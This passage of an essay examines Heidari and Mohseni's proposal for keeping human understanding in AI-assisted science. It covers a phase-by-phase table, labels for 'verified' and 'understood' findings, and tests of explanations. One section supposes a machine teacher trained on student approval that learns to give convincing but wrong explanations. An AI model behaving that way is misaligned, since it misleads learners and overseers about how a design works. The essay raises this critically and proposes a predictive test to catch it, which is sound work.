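The first part concerns a community, so nobody has to understand everything. A biologist can rely on a statistician because somebody in the community understands the statistics and can answer questions about them. If only the machine understands, there is nobody to ask. Heidari and Mohseni apply the test to each phase of research:

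| Phase | What AI may do | What people should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest questions and hypotheses | A named researcher answers for the choice and can reject the suggestions |
| Choosing a method | Propose and criticise methods | Researchers adopt only methods they understand well enough to judge |
| Doing the study | Much of the work in some fields, such as screening papers for a review, and little in others, such as ethnography | The parts of the work in which the understanding lies |
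| Checking the results | Nearly everything | Researchers understand the work, and any correction that changes a result |
| Interpreting the results | Offer alternative readings | A named author answers for each conclusion |
| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references | A human reviewer judges the central argument |

Beginners should do the work that builds skill themselves, without AI, until they are competent. Otherwise a field that has plenty of experts today could have nobody to replace them. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI help later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, and the help hadn't saved them much time.

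They also want papers to label machine-made findings as either verified or understood. A finding is verified if it has passed checks the field accepts, and understood if people can also explain, defend and contest it. Researchers who rely on a finding nobody understands should say so, and explaining such a finding should count as research. They should first explain the findings whose failure would do serious harm or on which many others depend.

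The detector designs would pass the second part of the test, since people chose the astronomical targets and the physical limits. They do less well on the first part. Physicists can recalculate any of them, but they can't fully explain the best design for neutron stars or easily adapt it to new conditions, so it would count as verified at most, and only in simulation. The supernova design is closer to being understood. Two labels seem too few for such cases, and Heidari and Mohseni treat understanding as a matter of degree. A label that named the parts people can explain would be more useful to an engineer.

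The most serious objection is that people may die if science slows down. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test would still let doctors use a treatment that works before anyone can explain it, as happened with general anaesthetics. They add that in an exceptional emergency, a community could decide democratically to skip the work of understanding for a time. They concede that explaining results that already work takes resources away from finding new ones.

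Another objection is that science loses understanding all the time. Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni answer that in the past the knowledge usually passed to other people, such as the programmers who wrote the software, whereas AI can take over both a task and the checking without anyone keeping the knowledge. This is a good answer for a field that lets AI run the whole research cycle. The loss is less worrying with Urania, because physicists understand how it works even when they cannot explain its designs.

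A practical weakness is that the companies that build the most capable systems don't have to follow a scientific community's rules, as Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge. They suggest that funders could support models under public control.

### Explanations that convince without being right

Heidari and Mohseni would test whether people understand a finding using methods universities already use, such as examinations, talks and replies to reviewers. Somebody who has learned a neat but wrong explanation might still do well in all of these. A machine teacher could make the problem worse, especially if its developers trained it on whether students found its explanations clear. It would then learn to produce explanations that people like, whether or not they correctly describe how a design works.

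Experiments on image classifiers show that an explanation can look sensible but reveal little about the network it is meant to explain. Some tools explain a classifier's decision by highlighting the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018), which Schut and colleagues cite, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's settings with random ones, erasing what it had learned. Some of the tools still highlighted much the same areas. Their explanations had looked sensible because they followed the outlines of objects in the picture.

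Mathematics has a similar problem, since OpenAI's readable argument about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't match the one that Lean checked. In the detector study, the simplified design for neutron stars had half the sensitivity of the original. Krenn and colleagues reported this, so readers can take it into account. If a machine teacher had explained the simplified design without mentioning the loss, a student could have understood that design correctly without learning that the original was twice as sensitive.

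The best protection is to test whether an explanation can predict something its author hasn't already shown. The test with infinitely heavy mirrors did this for the supernova design, and the new puzzles did it for the chess ideas. A machine teacher could be tested in the same way. After it explained a detector to a group of physicists, they would predict whether each of 20 changes would raise or lower the sensitivity, and a simulator would check their answers. Physicists who were guessing would get about ten right, so a group that got 17 right would have learned something. If another explanation left its readers equally confident but they got only ten right, it would have convinced them without helping them understand the detector.

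The changes would have to be ones the teacher hadn't discussed, or the physicists could simply remember the answers. Including a group that received no explanation would also help, because experts can predict a good deal from what they already know. For a detector, the test would mainly require some computing time and patience from the physicists. For a drug or a new material, each prediction might need its own laboratory experiment, so checking the explanation could take longer than checking the discovery.
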